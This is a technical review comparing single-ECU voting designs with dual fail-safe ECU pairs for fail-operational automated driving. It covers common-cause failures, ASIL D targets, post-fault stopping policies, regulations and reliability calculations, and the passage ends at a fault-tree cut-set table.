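# One System-on-Chip or Several Control Units for Fail-Operational Automated Driving: Choosing an Architecture and Limiting Common-Cause Failures

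## The two architectures and the ways they fail

A fail-operational driving system keeps an automated vehicle under control after one of the system's own parts has failed. Most cars on the road don't need one, because a driver takes over when an assistance function stops. A vehicle without a supervising driver needs another backup, so its designers install more processors than the driving task requires and have the working ones continue if others fail. They can put these processors on one chip, in one control unit, or in several control units that exchange messages. Keeping the processors together saves parts and wiring, but spreading them out reduces the number of events that can disable all of them at once.

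A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, and the United Nations (2026) then notified governments, giving them six months to object.

### When nobody is watching the road

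If a car's driving computer fails at 130 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, what has to happen next depends on who was supposed to be driving. The usual scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by the roles of the human and the automation in driving, and in the fallback when driving cannot continue as normal. At Level 2, the driver supervises all the time. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, high automation, the system has to manage its own fallback, and the person in the driver's seat may be asleep.

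According to Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, a Level 3 system must be temporarily fail-operational because it has to keep manoeuvring for a defined interval until the driver has taken over, while a Level 4 system cannot rely on a driver to take over.

A fail-silent computer stops all output when it fails, to avoid sending incorrect output. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2020) describes this as the normal failure reaction at Level 2, where a supervising driver is the backup. At Level 4 on the motorway, the same reaction leaves the car without steering commands while it travels 36 metres every second.

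Fail-safe is a broader term for a system that gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. Whether silence is such a condition depends on what the rest of the vehicle can do. A fail-operational system continues a required function for a stated time after the failure, possibly at reduced performance. Engineers call this reduced performance degraded operation, and the limp-home mode of a combustion engine is an example. An automated car in degraded operation might slow down and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop.

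Authors define fail-operational and related terms differently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found no definition of these terms in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, or in SAE's scale. They propose a stricter usage, in which a system is fail-operational only if it keeps at least its nominal performance, and otherwise fail-degraded. They also apply the label with respect to a particular combination of faults, since a system may survive one fault and not another.

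Their example is a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to the driver. If motor A has a fault, a mechanism cuts its torque to zero, so motor A is fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply the full required torque, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only part of that torque, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A designer can therefore learn rather little about the vehicle from the term "fail-safe" in a component's data sheet.

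### Processors, chips and boxes

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a vehicle computer with its own housing, board, power input and network connections. A system-on-chip (SoC) is a single integrated circuit that contains processors, accelerators, memory controllers and interfaces. A microcontroller unit (MCU) is a small processor with its own memory. In the reliability studies, each MCU represents one redundant processing path. A channel is a chain of hardware and software that can produce a driving command by itself.

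Engineers describe a redundant arrangement as M-out-of-N, or MooN, if it works while at least M of its N components work. A 2oo3 arrangement therefore survives the loss of one component. A 2oo2 arrangement fails if either component is lost, but two processors that have to agree can expose each other's errors. Lockstep applies that idea inside a chip, where two or more cores run the same instructions while hardware compares their outputs.

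A designer can build a 2oo3 vote from three cores, three chips or three boxes, and the choice determines what the paths share.

| Arrangement | What the processors still share | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Several processors on one die | The silicon and package, usually also clock and power supply | Lockstep cores; redundant processors inside one SoC |
| Several chips in one ECU | Board, housing, connectors and cooling | The single-ECU design with a 2oo3 vote |
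| Several ECUs | Vehicle power, wiring, sensors and software, unless the designer separates these too | The dual fail-safe pair |

The label "system on a chip" can be misleading in the reliability literature. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compare a "system on a chip" with a design made of several ECUs. But their system on a chip has four MCUs on one ECU, with a separate power supply for each of the three that process sensor data, which is the middle row of the table. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2023) keep the label in *Computer-Aided Design of Fault-Tolerant Hardware Architectures for Autonomous Driving Systems*, where they write that the vote takes place "on the same chip". That is true of the vote, which one of the four MCUs carries out, and it may be where the name comes from. The higher reliability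 they calculate for the single-ECU design therefore applies to several chips in a box and does not carry over to three cores on one die.

How much the packaging matters depends on where an assessor draws the fault-containment units, the parts of a system that are assumed to fail as a whole and independently of each other. In TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, Wilfried Steiner of the safety-computing firm TTTech gives the example of an ECU that contains a special chip for object recognition, and he counts the whole ECU as faulty if that chip fails. Under this convention, the three processing paths of a single-ECU design all sit in one fault-containment unit, so voting among them gives no protection if that unit fails. Julitz and colleagues in effect treat each MCU as a separate unit. Much of the disagreement over whether to use one box or several is about which of these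 boundaries the evidence can support.

### One processor fault in each design

Both reference designs go back to a 2020 thesis by B. Sari on fail-operational architectures, from which Julitz and colleagues took them.

In the single-ECU design, camera, radar and lidar feed three MCUs. Each MCU contains a monitoring block, a sensor-fusion block and a processing block, and has its own watchdog, a circuit that checks whether the processor is running properly. The three MCUs send their outputs to a fourth, where three cores each carry out a two-out-of-three (2oo3) comparison. A fourth core then votes on the three results and outputs the selected one.

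If a memory fault makes MCU 2 compute a steering angle of four degrees to the left while MCU 1 and MCU 3 compute zero, each of the three comparing cores discards the four degrees. The last core then confirms zero, so the steering never receives the wrong value. Nothing has to switch over, and the car could continue without the passengers noticing.

The voting rule determines what happens next. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a Level 4 motorway system with three channels. The channels run different software, so even healthy channels rarely produce identical numbers, and the voters check for similar outputs. If one channel is silent and the other two disagree, the voters send nothing and the vehicle carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre stored in advance. If two channels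 are silent, the voters accept the third channel's command, whereas a strict 2oo3 rule would stop at that point. Accepting the command keeps the car driving but, with no other channel left for comparison, leaves it exposed to an erratic failure, in which a component keeps sending wrong output.

The voter can also be a single point of failure. In a fault tree for a version of the single-ECU system with a 2oo4 arrangement of MCUs, Julitz and colleagues (2023) found two components that could each bring down the system alone: the core that performs the second vote and the power supply of the voting MCU. Drago and colleagues' design has two identical voters in parallel for this reason.

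The dual fail-safe design has two ECUs with independent power. Each contains two MCUs that process the sensor data and a third that compares their results. With the same memory fault in ECU 1, one result is four degrees and the other is zero, so there is no majority. As Heinrich and colleagues point out, comparing the outputs of a simple parallel pair can show that something has failed but not which unit is right. ECU 1 therefore switches itself off, including its healthy processor, and ECU 2 takes over the driving.

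From then on the system is only fail-safe until ECU 1 works again. A second disagreement, inside ECU 2, would switch off the last computer, so the car should use the remaining time to reach a safe place. The system has lost two of its four processing MCUs to one fault, compared with one of three in the single-ECU design. The design also depends on a handover. In the two-channel system that Schmid and colleagues verified with BMW, a working fallback has to be active within 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about seven metres. In the 2023 fault tree, the link between the ECUs is the only component that can defeat the pair by itself.

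The usual abbreviation for this arrangement, 2oo2DFS, is easy to misread. The "2oo2" describes the comparison inside each ECU, but the vehicle can keep driving with only one of the two ECUs. Sources also differ on what DFS stands for. In *Markov Chain-based Reliability Analysis for Automotive Fail-Operational Systems*, Kohn, Schneider and colleagues (2017) read it as "Diagnostic Fail Safe", while Julitz and colleagues read it as "dual-fail-safe".

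### Independent, common-cause and cascading failures

The walk-through above assumed a single fault in one processor. Both designs can handle this kind of failure, which is independent of failures in other processors. For example, a cracked solder joint under MCU 2 does not make MCU 3 more likely to fail.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from a single cause. If water gets into the housing of the single ECU and shorts the board, all three processing paths and their voter stop together. A second ECU elsewhere in the car would keep working. But an electrical fault that raises the vehicle's supply voltage beyond what the parts tolerate can destroy both ECUs, unless the designer has also separated their supplies.

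In a cascading failure, the failure of one component causes another to fail. For example, a defective processor in ECU 1 might flood a shared network with messages until ECU 2 no longer receives its sensor data in time. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, classifies both common-cause and cascading failures as dependent failures. It defines them separately but allows a cascading failure to be the root cause of a common-cause one, as when a short circuit in one chip pulls down a supply line and two neighbouring chips reset.

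Shared causes are most dangerous when they make components fail in the same way, which ISO calls common-mode failure. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of two lockstep processors whose outputs are compared by hardware cycle by cycle. A fault escapes detection only if both processors go wrong in exactly the same way. Two independent faults are very unlikely to cause this, but one disturbance acting on both processors could. The 2oo3 vote has the same weakness. If a shared defect makes MCU 1 and MCU 2 both compute four degrees to the left, they will outvote the healthy MCU 3 and steer the car out of its lane, which is much harder to deal with than if both had gone silent. Drago and colleagues call this a bad majority and treat it as a critical hazard for any architecture that relies on voting.

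### Failures per hour and ASIL D

Engineers express how often hardware fails as a rate per hour of operation, written λ. If the rate is constant, the probability that a component fails within t hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

where the approximation holds as long as λt is small. Because the rates are tiny, the industry counts in FIT (failures in time), and one FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours.

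ISO 26262 grades the strictness of its requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D for the most demanding cases. For random hardware failures, the ASIL D target is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. Steiner translates that rate into roughly one failure in ten thousand years of continuous operation, long enough that an individual driver will very probably never experience one. But a fleet of one million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, accumulates 4 × 10⁸ hours annually and at 10 FIT should have about four such failures a year.

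Single components often fail far more frequently than this, so meeting the target requires redundancy. A component with no redundant partner has to meet an even stricter limit. In their 2023 fault trees, Julitz and colleagues allow only 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour (0.1 FIT) for any part whose failure alone would stop the system.

The 10 FIT target covers random hardware failures, such as wear or a stray particle that flips a bit. ISO 26262 separately treats systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture. A software error present in all three MCUs has no useful rate in FIT. It affects all three at once whenever the triggering traffic situation occurs, and the standard counters it with requirements on how engineers develop and check the system. A single-ECU design and a dual fail-safe pair could each meet the target and still contain that error.

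## Deciding what must keep working after a failure, and for how long

The ASIL D target limits how often a function may fail, but it doesn't specify which functions must keep working after a failure. If a car with two ECUs only has to pull over after losing one, the other could be a modest computer that can follow a lane, brake and reach the hard shoulder. If the car has to finish its journey, the second ECU must be nearly as capable as the first and may have to drive for hours. An engineer who chooses the hardware before deciding what the car must do after a failure will probably buy too much or too little.

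*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the process BMW followed for Personal Pilot L3, its Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Developers first define how the product behaves, how it degrades and where it may operate. They then look for hazards, turn these into safety requirements for the vehicle, and design an architecture to meet them. In the paper's example, a traffic-jam system stops the car in its lane if the driver ignores a request to take over or if the system detects a condition that prevents it from continuing safely.

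### From a hazard to a time limit

Engineers describe each hazard as a traffic scenario paired with a dangerous vehicle behaviour, such as losing steering in a motorway bend. They leave out the cause at this stage. A flipped bit, a software bug or a misread camera image can make a car brake unnecessarily, and the danger to the car behind is the same in each case. The analysis therefore doesn't depend on how many ECUs the car will have.

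For a scenario that lasts a while, such as driving through a bend, Werling and colleagues estimate the rate of injuries as

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = p_{\text{scenario}} \cdot \lambda_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot p_{\text{collision}} \cdot p_{\text{injury}}$$

where $p_{\text{scenario}}$ is the share of driving time spent in the scenario and $\lambda_{\text{behaviour}}$ is the hourly rate of the dangerous behaviour within it. The last two factors are the probabilities that the behaviour leads to a collision and that the collision injures someone.

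A designer can also solve the formula for the highest tolerable failure rate. The paper's made-up accident figures put the rate for human drivers at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. Suppose the designer allots one per cent of that to losing steering in bends, that cars spend a tenth of their time in bends, that half of these failures end in a collision, and that 30% of the collisions injure someone severely. Steering may then fail at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour spent in bends. ISO 26262 uses a coarser method, in which engineers sort severity, exposure and controllability into classes and read the ASIL from a table.

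If the risk is too high, the designer can write a stricter requirement or change the product. Werling and colleagues find that changing the product usually has the largest effect on risk. A lower top speed, for instance, makes collisions less severe and gives a backup more time to take over.

The next step is to decide what the car must still do after each fault. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes one way to record this, a minimum equipment list that names the subsystems that must be fault-free in a given mode. A car might need both ECUs and all its forward sensors to drive at 130 km/h, but only one ECU, the front radar and a camera to reach the next exit at 80 km/h. If any of these also fails, the car has to stop.

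The time allowed for detection and switchover follows from the geometry of the road. Take a car that enters a bend of one kilometre radius at 130 km/h just as its steering freezes straight ahead. Relative to the lane, it drifts outwards with an acceleration of $v^2/R$, or about 1.3 m/s². With 90 centimetres between its wheels and the lane marking, it crosses the line after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9}{1.3}} \approx 1.2 \text{ seconds}$$

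At 60 km/h it would take about 2.5 seconds. A wrong command leaves less time than a missing one. If a faulty ECU's steering command accelerates the car sideways at 4 m/s², the car reaches the line in 0.7 seconds.

In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazardous event that could follow it. Within that interval, the system must detect the fault and switch to the backup, and the backup must correct the car's course. In the 200 milliseconds that Schmid and colleagues allowed for their BMW fallback, the car in the bend would drift less than three centimetres, leaving the backup room to steer back.

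*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how automated vehicles prepare for unexpected events. It finds that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle by switching to a fallback after the fault is detected. Planning ahead for several possible outcomes is more common when dealing with other road users.

### Continuing, slowing down or stopping

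How long the surviving channel must keep working depends on what the car does after the failure. It can continue the trip as before, continue with reduced ability, or perform only a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Suppose a car has two channels that fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that either fails in a given hour is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The probability of losing both is this figure multiplied by the probability that the remaining channel also fails before the car has stopped.

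| Policy after the first failure | Time on one channel | Probability that the survivor fails | Loss of both, per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the trip | Ten hours | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Continue with reduced ability | One hour, to a workshop | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre only | Ten minutes, to a safe place | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Even the ten-hour trip stays below the ASIL D target. But if the owner puts off the repair and keeps driving, the pair reaches that limit after 50 hours on one channel, about six weeks of driving at 400 hours a year. An unnoticed backup failure can leave a car running on one channel for just as long.

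The table makes stopping early look far safer partly because it leaves out the danger of the stop itself. A fleet of one million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about 8,000 first failures annually. If every car continued for ten hours after a first failure, both channels would be lost in a moving car about 0.8 times a year. If every car stopped within ten minutes, that would happen about once in 75 years, but the fleet would also make 8,000 unplanned stops a year. Each early stop therefore avoids about a one-in-10,000 chance of losing both channels. If more than one stop in 10,000 caused a crash as bad as losing both channels would, continuing would be safer. A stop in a live motorway lane at night may well be that dangerous, but a stop in a service area almost certainly isn't.

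The argument for the middle policy is that driving for an hour at reduced speed adds little to the probability of failure and lets the car choose where to stop. But it requires a more capable surviving channel, one that can handle traffic, junctions and perhaps rain.

These figures hold only for independent failures. If one cause disables both channels, there is no survivor, and a shorter stop doesn't help.

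### The policy as a design variable

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, choose the post-fault policy and the hardware together. They argue that how much redundancy a vehicle needs depends on both the fault and what the vehicle has to do afterwards.

One method starts with a list of the capabilities that the vehicle needs in each driving condition, such as detecting objects in fog. For each fault, a policy sets how much of a capability must remain, as a fraction of the intact vehicle's. Perception must reach 0.85 in normal operation, 0.70 for continued driving with reduced ability and 0.50 for a stop. Vehicle control must reach 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80 in the same three cases. A program then disables components and checks whether the rest of the vehicle meets these minimums, both overall and in each of four directions. Only designs that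 pass get a cost estimate, so a saving cannot make up for a shortfall in safety.

Ferreira and Fallahi tried this on a hypothetical Level 4 city vehicle with 18 components, including eight sensors and two computers. The design passed the overall check but failed the directional one in six cases. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The same hardware passed once the policy required the vehicle to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

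The rear camera was the only component that the vehicle could do without, and none of 612 attempts to remove two components at once succeeded. Consolidating functions worked better. When one sensor took over part of the work of another of the same type, 130 of 192 cases passed, and 112 of those made it possible to remove a sensor that the vehicle otherwise needed.

The largest saving, 5.55% of lifecycle cost, came from merging the rear lidar into the front one. This merger required changing the policy for four of the five types of sensor fault, so that the vehicle stops instead of continuing to drive. The merged design cost less than the original under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions, but saved only 0.75% under the least favourable set.

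The study did not use a real vehicle. Ferreira and Fallahi chose the performance and cost figures to demonstrate the method, including the assumption that half of the rear lidar's capability would transfer to the front one. They also left out the cost of interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, which favours designs that stop more often. The 5.55% could therefore shrink or disappear for a robotaxi operator who has to send a tow truck each time a vehicle stops.

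The study is less informative about the choice between one ECU and several. Neither of the vehicle's two computers could be left out, but Ferreira and Fallahi varied the policy only for sensor faults and always required continued driving after a computer failure. They did not test whether a stop-only policy would permit a smaller second computer. A second computer would still be needed, since even a stop requires 80% of normal control performance and a vehicle whose only computer has failed has no control. The model also treats common causes as a separate problem, so it cannot show whether the two computers should share a box.

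### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping, gives the most concrete timings. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. The car should brake no harder than 4 m/s², so stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds. For an in-lane stop under this regulation, a surviving channel may therefore need to last only about 20 seconds. The text may have changed, because the Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those up for amendment in June 2026.

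The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, is not yet in force. The six-month objection period began with the UN notification of 30 July, so the regulation can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. In the EU, manufacturers can already seek approval for fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

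A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. It does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of such a regulation.

The global regulation leaves the design of failure responses to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the June amendments, manufacturers must describe how an automated driving feature responds to failures. Redundancy is one possible response, and others include fallback operation, diverse systems and removing the automated function.

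The UN texts also allow some flexibility in where the car stops. They call the end state a mitigated risk condition, and manufacturers must report a failure to reach it when it is necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft, points out that manufacturers need not report a stop in an "unsafe location", a term the draft does not define.

China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. After most failures, the surviving channel must therefore sense the neighbouring lanes as well as the road ahead, which a backup built only to brake in its lane would not do.

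The ISO standards govern how engineers justify a design. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 starts from a safe description of the intended function and addresses deviations from it. It therefore does not determine whether the car should finish its trip. But it requires an emergency operation if the car cannot reach a safe state quickly enough, and the designer must specify how long the car can stay in that operation without unreasonable risk.

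ISO/TS 5083 covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems more directly. Its 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, includes the fallback and behaviour after an incident among the capabilities needed for safety. ISO published the specification as guidance in April 2025, and the draft presents particular designs as "example solutions".

None of these rules appears to prescribe a number of ECUs. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), automated-driving researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the UN regulation technology neutral and describes its requirements as performance-based. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for a Level 4 car with a single ECU, but would have to explain what would bring the car to a safe stop if that ECU lost power.

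## Calculating reliability when failures are independent

A manufacturer can't show by road testing alone that a driving computer meets the ASIL D target, because a computer that met it would run for thousands of years, on average, before failing. Engineers usually build a mathematical model of the system instead, measure or estimate the failure rates of its parts, and calculate the reliability of the whole. Butler and Johnson (1995) describe this method in a NASA tutorial, *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*. They call it an art rather than an exact science, because the result depends so heavily on the model.

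Julitz and colleagues provide the most direct calculations for choosing between one ECU and several. Their 2022 study uses a Markov model to compare voting arrangements, and their 2023 study adds fault trees for the two reference designs. The single ECU does better in both studies, but most of its calculated advantage comes from the voting rule and would be the same if the processors were in separate boxes.

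### The Markov model

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states and the rates at which it moves between them, with the next move depending only on the current state. Kohn and colleagues had already used one for the dual fail-safe arrangement. In the model of Julitz and colleagues (2022), each state (m, s) gives the number of working MCUs, m, and working sensors, s. A system with three of each starts in state (3, 3) and has 16 states, down to (0, 0).

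Each MCU fails at a constant rate $\lambda_M$ and each sensor at a constant rate $\lambda_S$. From state (m, s), the system can make two moves:

- to (m − 1, s), at the rate $m\lambda_M$, when an MCU fails
- to (m, s − 1), at the rate $s\lambda_S$, when a sensor fails

The rate includes the factor m because any of the m working MCUs could fail next. In a group of three, the first MCU failure therefore occurs at rate $3\lambda_M$ and the second at $2\lambda_M$. The model has no repair, so the counts never go up.

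A matrix A holds these rates. Its rows stand for the state the system leaves and its columns for the state it enters, and each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. A vector P(t) lists the probability of being in each state at time t. It changes according to

$$\frac{dP(t)}{dt} = A^{T}P(t), \qquad P(t) = e^{A^{T}t}P(0)$$

where P(0) gives probability 1 to the state in which everything works. The matrix exponential plays the same role for many connected states as $e^{-\lambda t}$ does for one component.

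If the system needs at least M of its $N_M$ MCUs and S of its $N_S$ sensors, its reliability is the total probability of all the states that satisfy both conditions:

$$R(t) = \sum_{m \ge M,\; s \ge S} P_{m,s}(t)$$

Three MCUs with a 2oo3 vote, leaving out the sensors, are a small enough case to solve by hand. The probability that all three still work is $e^{-3\lambda t}$, and the probability that exactly two work is $3(e^{-2\lambda t} - e^{-3\lambda t})$. The vote succeeds in both states, so

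$$R(t) = 3e^{-2\lambda t} - 2e^{-3\lambda t}$$

An engineer can get the same result without a Markov model by counting the combinations of working processors. Since sensors and MCUs fail independently here, the system's reliability is the reliability of the sensors multiplied by that of the MCUs. Butler and Johnson advise using fault trees, which are easier to solve, as long as faults are permanent, their order doesn't matter and the system never reconfigures itself. The 2022 study meets all three conditions. A designer needs a Markov model after adding repair or a computer that drops faulty processors from the vote.

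### Which arrangements passed the selection

Julitz and colleagues set the failure rate at 10⁻⁴ per hour for an MCU and 10⁻⁵ for a sensor. They allowed up to four MCUs but, because of cost, only up to three sensors. Their reference system has one sensor and one MCU, without redundancy. They write each arrangement as a pair, so 2oo3/2oo4 means two of three sensors and two of four MCUs.

Julitz and colleagues ruled out arrangements at both ends of the reliability range. NooN arrangements need every component, so they fail at the first loss, and 3oo3/3oo3 was one of the two least reliable. The 1ooN arrangements, which need only one component, were the most reliable, but the team rejected them because they cannot diagnose their own faults by majority vote. It also rejected mixtures of the two, such as 3oo3/1oo3.

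That left 2oo3/2oo3 among the systems with three MCUs and 2oo3/2oo4 among those with four, and they preferred the four-MCU system. They write that space travel, the military and nuclear power plants already use 2oo4 systems, while the car industry mostly discusses 2oo2 and 2oo3. They leave open whether the gain is worth the extra hardware.

They also consider 2oo2 sensors with 2oo4 MCUs a good choice, on the grounds that the sensor arrangement changes reliability only marginally. The difference looks small on a plot that covers thousands of hours, but it is large over a single drive. After 5,000 hours, the system survives with a probability of 82% with 2oo3 sensors and 75% with 2oo2 sensors. Over a ten-hour drive, the same rates give a failure probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ with 2oo3 sensors and 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 2oo2 sensors, some 6,000 times higher. Even with 2oo3 sensors, most of the failure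 probability comes from the sensors, so a designer who has already chosen 2oo4 MCUs would gain little from better processors. A 2oo2 set of sensors is also a NooN arrangement of the kind they had ruled out.

### Formulas for the processors

Let p be the probability that one processor survives the drive. A 2oo3 vote succeeds if all three processors survive (p³) or exactly two do (3p²(1 − p)). The same counting works for 2oo4. *Zuverlässigkeitsbewertung von fehlertoleranten Systemarchitekturen für hoch- und vollautomatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (Julitz, 2021), the master's thesis that preceded the two papers, gives the general formula for any M-out-of-N vote.

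In the dual fail-safe design, an ECU works only if both of its processors do, with probability p². The car loses its driving computer only if both ECUs have failed, so the reliability is 1 − (1 − p²)². The three results are

$$R_{2oo3} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

$$R_{2oo4} = 6p^2 - 8p^3 + 3p^4$$

$$R_{DFS} = 2p^2 - p^4$$

At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, a processor's probability p of surviving a ten-hour drive is about 0.999. The table gives the probability that each arrangement fails within one hour, ten hours, and 400 hours, which is a year of driving without repairs.

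| Arrangement | One hour | Ten hours | 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻² |
| 2oo3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 2oo4 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dual fail-safe | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻³ |

The ten-hour figures can be checked by counting the pairs of processor failures that would stop the car. A 2oo3 vote fails if any two of its three processors fail. Three processors form three pairs, and both processors in a pair fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, so the total is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Four processors form six pairs. In the dual fail-safe design, two of those pairs are harmless because both failures are in the same ECU and the other ECU keeps working. Each of the other four pairs disables both ECUs, which gives 4 × 10⁻⁶. With a 2oo4 vote, no pair of failures stops the car, and the system fails only if at least three processors fail.

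So a single ECU with a 2oo3 vote fails three times for every four failures of the dual fail-safe pair. This difference is small given how uncertain the underlying failure rates are, but the single ECU needs only three processing MCUs instead of four. The thousandfold difference appears only between 2oo4 and dual fail-safe. Both have four processing MCUs, but the 2oo4 voter can use any two that survive, while an MCU in the dual fail-safe design is useless once its partner has failed.

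These formulas don't depend on where the processors are. Four ECUs with one processor each, voting 2oo4 over a network, would get the same 4 × 10⁻⁹ if the network and voter never failed. Ferreira and Fallahi observe that studies of this type usually evaluate architectures chosen in advance. This study paired the better voting rule with the single ECU and did not test a 2oo4 vote across several ECUs.

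The formulas also assume a perfect voter. If a single voter can stop the system by failing, its failure probability must be added to the result. Drago and colleagues assign simple parts such as voters a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ over ten hours. That is about three times the failure probability of the 2oo3 processors and 2,500 times that of the 2oo4 processors, so adding a fourth processor behind such a voter would waste money. Drago and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using two voters in parallel. The dual fail-safe formula is similarly optimistic because it assumes that the comparison inside each ECU catches every fault and that the handover always works.

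### Short trips and late crossings

After enough time without repair, every one of these arrangements becomes less reliable than a single processor. To find the point at which this happens, set each formula equal to p and solve. For 2oo3 this gives p = 1/2, which a processor with failure rate λ reaches after

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}$$

or 6,931 hours at 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Julitz reports the same number of hours, although the thesis prints the rate as 10⁻³. For 2oo4 the crossing comes at p ≈ 0.23, after 1.46/λ or about 14,600 hours. The dual fail-safe pair crosses first, at p ≈ 0.62, after 0.48/λ or about 4,800 hours.

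A two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote is more reliable than a single processor only while each processor is more likely to be working than to have failed. After that, the chance that at least two of the three still work is lower than the chance that any particular one does. A 2oo4 vote needs only two of its four processors, so it remains more reliable than a single processor for longer.

The crossings also make the mean time to failure, which engineers often use to compare systems, misleading. The mean is 5/(6λ), or 8,333 hours, for 2oo3 and 10,000 hours for the single processor. Choosing by the mean would therefore favor the single processor, even though it is more than 300 times as likely as 2oo3 to fail during a ten-hour drive.

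A car driven 400 hours a year takes about 17 years to reach 6,931 hours, and the crossing would matter only if nobody replaced a failed processor in all that time. The calculation assumes that everything works at the start. Butler and Johnson point out that this amounts to assuming perfect maintenance between missions, and that high reliability depends strongly on the mission being short. A car meets this assumption at the start of every drive if it tests all its processors first and does not set off when one has failed.

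Shortening the drive from ten hours to one makes a 2oo3 failure 100 times less likely and a 2oo4 failure 1,000 times less likely. Shortening the repair interval has the same effect. If every fault in a 2oo3 system is found and repaired after each one-hour drive, the system fails at an average rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A 2oo4 system repaired once a year averages about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twenty times as high, so a good start-up test does more for safety than a fourth processor. Neither system meets the ASIL D target at these processor failure rates.

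Yet the studies use the late part of the curves to choose between arrangements. Julitz and colleagues preferred 2oo3/2oo4 in 2022 because it crosses the reference much later than 2oo3/2oo3. In 2023, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ for every component, they compared the curves at 10⁸ hours, which is over 11,000 years. Their choice is sound because 2oo4 also does better on short drives, but the same method could easily have led them to the wrong arrangement. For example, a 3oo5 vote crosses the single processor's curve at exactly the same time as 2oo3, as the thesis notes. Over a ten-hour drive, however, the failure probability of 3oo5 is 10⁻⁸, which is 300 times lower than that of 2oo3.

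Julitz also tried failure rates that change with age. The 2oo3 crossing comes earlier when failures cluster early in life and later when they come mostly from wear. It always falls at p = 1/2, so ageing only changes how long a processor takes to reach that value.

### Cut sets in one ECU and in two

The Markov model treats an MCU as a single object and leaves out the voter. Julitz and colleagues (2023) used more detailed fault trees, which work backwards from a system failure to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They divided each MCU into its three blocks, its watchdog and its power supply. One tree describes a single ECU with a 2oo4 vote, and the other describes a dual fail-safe pair. Both include 2oo3 sensors.

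They counted each tree's cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of component failures that bring the system down. A cut set's order is the number of components in it.

| Order | One ECU | Two ECUs |
|---|---|---|
| First (one component) | 2 | 1 |
| Second (two components) | 4 | 67 |
| Third (three components) | 112 | 144 |

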